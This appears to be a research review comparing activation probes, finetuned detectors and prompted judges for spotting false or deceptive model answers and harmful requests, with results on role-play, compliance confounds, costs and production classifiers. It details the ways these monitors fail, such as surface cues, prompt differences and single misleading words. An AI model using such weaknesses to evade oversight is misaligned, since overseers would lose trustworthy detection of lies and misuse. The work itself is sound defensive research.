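A difference-of-means probe trained on the ally prompts has w = (1, 2) − (0, 0) = (1, 2). It separates those prompts perfectly. On the rival prompts, it gives a score of 4 when the bit is 0 and a score of 1 when the bit is 1. It ranks every pair in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0, although the first entry still contains the bit.

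If we now train the probe on all four prompts, the average activation is (1, 1) when the bit is 1 and (0, 1) when it is 0, so w = (1, 0). The probe's output does not depend on the prescribed answer, and it scores 1.0 on rivals.

The result also depends on which property influences the activations more. If the first entry were twice the bit and the second were the prescribed answer, a probe trained only on ally prompts would have w = (2, 1) and would rank the rival prompts correctly. This fits Jayabahu's finding that such probes reversed only in later layers, where the model prepares its answer.

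The experiment shows that the bit remains available, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The probes trained on both kinds of prompt also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers. Bhandari and colleagues' four-class labels similarly separate correctness from the appended word for ordinary questions.

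A probe can score perfectly on held-out prompts like those it was trained on and still fail on others. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B an instruction to deceive rivals, worded in 14 ways, and trained a new probe on the ally prompts for each wording. On rival prompts, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe, trained with a different instruction, scored at least 0.875 with every wording. With one wording, both the new probe and the fixed probe were perfect on held-out ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. If researchers train a new probe for each model or prompt, they can mistake a change in the probe for a change in what the model represents.

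### Role-play and personas

Role-play separates truth from several other properties. When a model plays a flat-earther, a false answer may follow its instructions, express the character's belief and be the most likely reply. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) uses 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation and a medieval physician. Three models produced 8,916 answers, half in character and half as an ordinary assistant.

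The researchers labelled an answer a lie when it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said. Under a different definition, an answer that fits the character might not be a lie, so the test measures whether a probe follows the assistant's view or the character's.

In the first version of the test, true answers came after the assistant's system prompt and false ones after a character's system prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting which prompt was used. In the second version, both true and false answers came after the character's prompt, so detecting the prompt no longer helped.

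The researchers also built three tests in which truth runs opposite to another property:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, and the wrong answer, "[11]", has the right ones.

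The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for six of the nine earlier linear probes and for a new one.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
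| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Apollo probe and the Did-You-Lie probe fell below chance when both answers followed the same prompt, so much of their success in the first version must have come from differences between the prompts. On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance. The exception, a probe built from one yes-no question about deception, scored 0.956 there but 0.196 in the first role-play test.

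Compliance does not explain every failure, so some other property must be involved. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt had the worst compliance score, 0.032, but kept nearly all of its accuracy when both answers came after the character's prompt. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

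The new probe was trained on simple facts, their negations, and yes-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. That instruction makes the false answer both the compliant one and the more likely one, much as Jayabahu's rival prompts separate the bit from the prescribed answer. The probe's perfect compliance score is therefore expected. The role-play results are better evidence, because the training contained no characters. On role-play, the probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models and did worst on fictional characters. The test covers only single replies to short factual questions, but models can also drift into a character over a long conversation.

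Sturgeon and colleagues addressed one of these problems by comparing false claims that a historical figure would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a difference in probe scores should reflect the figure's view rather than present-day truth. But they trained their truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's data, the same source as the weak probe in the table's first row, so the small effect of role-play on their scores could be partly due to the probes. They also put the claims in the user's message, so the model had not necessarily endorsed them.

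The direction a probe should use may also depend on the model's persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) finds that directions for traits such as assertiveness differ with the character a model is playing. Probes built for the ordinary assistant may therefore work less well on other characters. The study concerns traits, so it is only indirect evidence about truth probes.

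### Which faults a finetuned detector would share

If truth and the prescribed answer agree in every training example, a detector of either one gets the same training loss, so a finetuned model can learn the wrong one just as a probe can. A finetuned detector might still favour truth if its input includes a question such as "Is this answer correct?", because the model has already learned what the question means. Jayabahu tested only probes, so it is unknown whether including the question would be enough. Adding training examples where the two labels differ should help both probes and finetuned detectors.

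Both probes and finetuned models can also use surface cues. Kirin compared a probe with finetuned models that had access only to the text. Each detector predicted from the first 48 tokens of an answer whether the answer would be correct, and the comparison included only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. The probe on Ouro-RLTT had an AUROC of 0.758. DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, reached 0.770 after finetuning, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.552 when finetuned with LoRA.

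Question difficulty could account for much of this. On these answers, the length of the question and the number of logical steps it needed gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question, using a second set of harder questions. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and DeBERTa did in 72%.

The probe and DeBERTa may both have been detecting which answer finished first. In a larger group of 237 such pairs, the wrong answer usually did. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the ones in which the wrong answer did not finish first. DeBERTa's similar overall score suggests that much of the useful information was visible in the text. These comparisons involve finetuned text classifiers, so they do not show what finetuning Ouro itself would achieve.

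Finetuning can overcome a shortcut when the detector has to check the answer to do well on its training data. Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA detector did much better with real answers than with swapped ones, so it relied on more than the question's difficulty. But Hopkins and colleagues' finetuned lie detectors seem to have learned what lies looked like in particular settings, even when trained on several kinds of lie.

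Sensitivity to wording may be easier for finetuning to reduce. Haller and colleagues' probes lost accuracy even when trained on the altered text, which suggests that the frozen activations separated true from false less clearly. Finetuning can change those activations, and training on many wordings might make them more consistent. P(True) declined faster than the probes, so a detector that replies in words can also be fragile, but that method involved no finetuning.

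The effect of role-play on a finetuned detector depends on where the detector runs. If it runs in the same conversation as the model playing a character, the system prompt can influence its activations and verdict. A separate copy could judge the finished answer in a new conversation, without the character's instructions, but it could still learn to reward compliance or a familiar style from its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* did not include a finetuned detector.

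## Costs, and results on other monitoring tasks

A linear probe takes almost no extra compute if the monitored model has already processed the text. A finetuned detector usually needs a second pass through a model, which can double the compute required. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from tasks other than truthfulness, such as spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. For those tasks, developers often combine the two approaches, with a probe screening everything and a larger model checking a small share of cases.

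### The running cost per token

A language model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. A linear probe on an activation of 8,192 numbers needs 16,384 operations, so the model does about 8.5 million times as many operations as the probe.

The model also compares each token with the others in the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that this takes 1.3 million operations per token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the text. This adds about 4% to the computation per token for a text of 4,000 tokens and doubles it at about 107,000 tokens. The linear probe's computation per token is the same for texts of any length.

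The table compares the extra cost of several detectors for a 70-billion-weight model.

| Detector | Extra operations per token | Share of the model's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 16,384 | 0.00001% |
| LoRA, rank 8, in the same pass | up to 207 million | 0.15% |
| Retrained last layer that shares the earlier layers | 1.7 billion | 1.2% |
| Separate finetuned model with 8 billion weights | 16 billion | 11% |
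| Separate finetuned copy | 140 billion | 100% |
| The same model as a prompted judge | 140 billion, plus the instructions | over 100% |

LoRA adds little compute only when the detector runs in the same pass that produces the answer. Running it in a separate pass, so that it cannot change the answer, takes as much compute as running a full finetuned copy. LoRA still saves memory. At two bytes per weight, a rank-8 detector adds about 0.2 gigabytes to the original model, while a finetuned copy adds 140.

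A prompted judge has to process its instructions as well as the text, and it is slower still if it writes out its reasoning. Asking the question at the end of the original conversation would take less compute, because the model could reuse its earlier computations. A 100-token question after 1,000 tokens of text would take about a tenth of the compute of a full pass, and so would prompted probing. McKenzie and colleagues mention that this would save compute but did not test how it affects accuracy.

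A probe loses its computational advantage when it scores text that the probed model didn't generate because, as *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out, this takes a full pass through the model. For example, Rathmayr and colleagues' probe for unsupported statements scores another model's answers and needs about 35 times as many operations per token as LettuceDetect, the small finetuned classifier in their comparison.

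Counting operations also leaves out the time needed to move activations and wait for scores. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay on Beam, a Reflection AI model that uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. The probe has about 350,000 weights and adds roughly 0.0015% to the number of operations. But when the probe shared a GPU with the model and 64 people were using the system, output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system held back each token until its score arrived.

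Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the system then needed five GPUs instead of four, so its output per GPU was about 20% lower than without monitoring.

### The cost of labels and training

Probes and finetuned detectors both need labelled examples, and labelling can cost more than training. Obeso and colleagues paid $0.70 per answer, so labelling 22,000 long answers at that rate would cost about $15,000. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing for their whole project, including failed experiments.

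Training times in that project were similar for both methods. Probes took up to two hours on one GPU, using activations saved in advance. Full finetuning took about two hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and three for a 12-billion-parameter one, on faster GPUs. Probes had a greater advantage for large models. The researchers trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that they could not finetune for technical reasons.

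Probes may also need fewer labels. McKenzie and colleagues' probes learned from fewer examples than a fully finetuned Llama-3.1-8B. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with only one to ten positive examples (spam or dishonest answers). Using many ordinary examples, rather than one per positive example, raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, averaged over the five best kinds of probe. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was at most 0.007.

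The study also used GPT-4o mini to write more examples of spam. Adding a moderate number helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. The study did not include a finetuned detector, so it doesn't show how well finetuning would work with so few examples.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples and to label six separate test datasets.

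Their main probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and has two lists of weights, q and v. It computes

p = sigmoid(Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ)), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ).

The list v scores each token's activation, and q determines how much that score counts. This weighting makes the probe nonlinear, but a linear probe that gave every token equal weight did almost as well.

To compare the probe with other methods, the researchers finetuned all the weights of four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They also prompted those four models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They did not finetune the two largest models, so the study does not show how close a probe comes to the performance of a finetuned version of the model it reads.

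The probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. It beat the finetuned 1-billion-parameter models and the finetuned Gemma-3-12B, but finetuned Llama-3.1-8B did better. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that poor training settings worsened Gemma-3-12B's performance.

Prompted Llama-3.3-70B did best, although the paper gives its AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The probe achieved 97% of that model's advantage over guessing if the first figure is right, and 89% if the second is. The difference was clearer at a false positive rate of only 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

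A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse than the probe, so vocabulary alone cannot explain the probe's success. Single words could still mislead the probe, which flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" but not the same question without the word "emergency".

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kinds of data used in the tests improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The finetuned models did not get these extra examples, and they might have improved just as much with them.

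McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in two stages:

1. Run the probe on every conversation.
2. Select the conversations with scores closest to the median, where the probe is least certain.
3. Run the language model on those conversations and average the two scores.
4. Keep the probe's score for the rest.

Adding finetuned Llama-3.1-8B to the probe on 40% of conversations worked as well as using Llama alone on all of them. Some combinations beat both the probe and the language model, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. Combining the probe with prompted Llama-3.3-70B came close to that model's best score with much less compute, but did not beat it.

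Selecting cases near the median makes sense here because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would fall among clearly harmless conversations. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend using this exact rule in practice.

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes check the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares them with three prompted Gemini models and reports that the probes perform better at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. In the detailed results, whether the probes perform better depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted.

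The table gives two versions of a weighted error rate, where lower is better. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack in the main version and fifty times as much in the alternative.

| Detector | Main weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe (nonlinear) | 2.64% | 0.88% |
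| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the text | 6.18% | 1.63% |

The selected probe beat only the smallest Gemini model with the main weights. It beat all three with the alternative weights, though its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is small and the study's error bars are wide.

The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. When a short request for an attack came with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, the selected probe missed 3% of the attacks, while the linear probe missed 99% because it averaged over the whole input.

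Kramár and colleagues then added a second stage. The probe decides the cases with very low or very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. If the first stage costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂ and a share f of cases reaches it, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

Passing 8% of cases on to Flash therefore costs about 8% as much as running Flash on all of them, although an appendix lists the share passed on as about 3%. The researchers report that this combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, but the uncertainty ranges overlap here too. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

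### Retraining only the last layer

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared a probe with a finetuned model as large as the one the probe reads, which the other two studies did not do. The researchers trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They finetuned the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family and four smaller ones, trained linear probes, and retrained only the last layers of another copy of the largest model.

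The costs in the table are shares of the cost of running the largest model. The figures for the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model.

| Detector | Added cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between separate finetuned models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | about the same as the moving-average probe |
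| Last layer retrained, with an added question | 4.25% | about the same as a separate finetuned model costing 25% |

The first probe scores each token and computes a moving average, mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁, starting from zero. The prompt's score is the highest value of m. A single token that scores 0.9 after a run of zeros gives 0.45, but three such tokens in a row give 0.79. A probe that instead averaged over the whole prompt did worse than a separate model with a compute overhead of 0.6%.

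The linear probe was clearly worse than the fully finetuned largest model, but retraining one layer closed most of the gap. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The retrained layer branches off from the original model, so it doesn't change the model's answers.

When a partly retrained model and a smaller, fully finetuned model did equally well on the test, the partly retrained model had a higher loss on data like the training data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's features help with unfamiliar prompts. Using either a moving-average probe or a retrained layer as the first stage and the largest model as the second cut compute by a factor of more than ten without significantly worsening performance.

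In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a production system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers in two stages. The system uses one fortieth of the compute of a single-classifier baseline and refuses 0.05% of requests in real traffic. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7% for the first generation. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not measure how much the probes contributed.

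### Specialised monitors

A small finetuned model can also be a strong alternative to a probe. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller finetuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best methods for detecting harassment and violence. This evidence is anecdotal, as they give no scores, and the smaller model was trained on a different and larger dataset.

Alfano and colleagues' probe shows how much a large set of labels can help. They trained it on more than a million labelled sections of conversations in which an AI agent carries out computer tasks. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful sections, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a much larger language model given only a prompt.

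On single requests, the probe had the highest AUROC, but all three prompted language models did better when the false positive rate was below 10%. The probe's advantage therefore depended on the kind of text. The probe was also trained on a million labels that the prompted models lacked, and a language model finetuned on the same labels might have done better.

Making a linear probe more complex did not always help much. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added terms that multiply activation entries together. On harmful prompts, this raised the F1 score by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points across four models. They also built a cascade that computes the extra terms only when the simpler ones leave the verdict uncertain. It nearly matched the full probe, but the compute it saves is tiny compared with the compute needed to run the language model.

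### What carries over to truth detection

The compute estimates also apply to truth probes that read the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The accuracy results carry over less well, because a detector can often recognise a medical emergency or a request for an attack from the text alone, but has to know the fact to judge whether a date is correct. A small finetuned model may therefore be good at finding dangerous requests and poor at finding false statements. We can infer little about how it would compare with a probe on truth from the result that a probe matches a separate model using 2% of the monitored model's compute.

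Kramár and colleagues also tried their probes on TruthfulQA, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.93, and the best nonlinear probe had a median AUROC of 0.95. Nonlinear probes had a large advantage on long inputs, but only a 0.02 advantage on these much shorter texts.

Two-stage detection could work for truthfulness, but it would probably save less compute than it does for harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful requests are a negligible share of traffic, so a good first stage can clear almost everything. Wrong answers are far more common. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' training data, Llama-3.1-8B got 32% of multiple-choice questions wrong, so even a perfect first stage would have to send about a third of the model's answers to the second stage.

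For long answers, a second stage could use web search to check only the entities that a probe flags. In the earlier example of an answer with 60 entities, six of them invented, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe would flag about nine, including about four of the invented ones. The second stage would then need about nine searches instead of 60. If the searches were always right, they would remove every false alarm, but the system would still miss the roughly two invented entities that the probe had not flagged. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more invented entities but require more searches.
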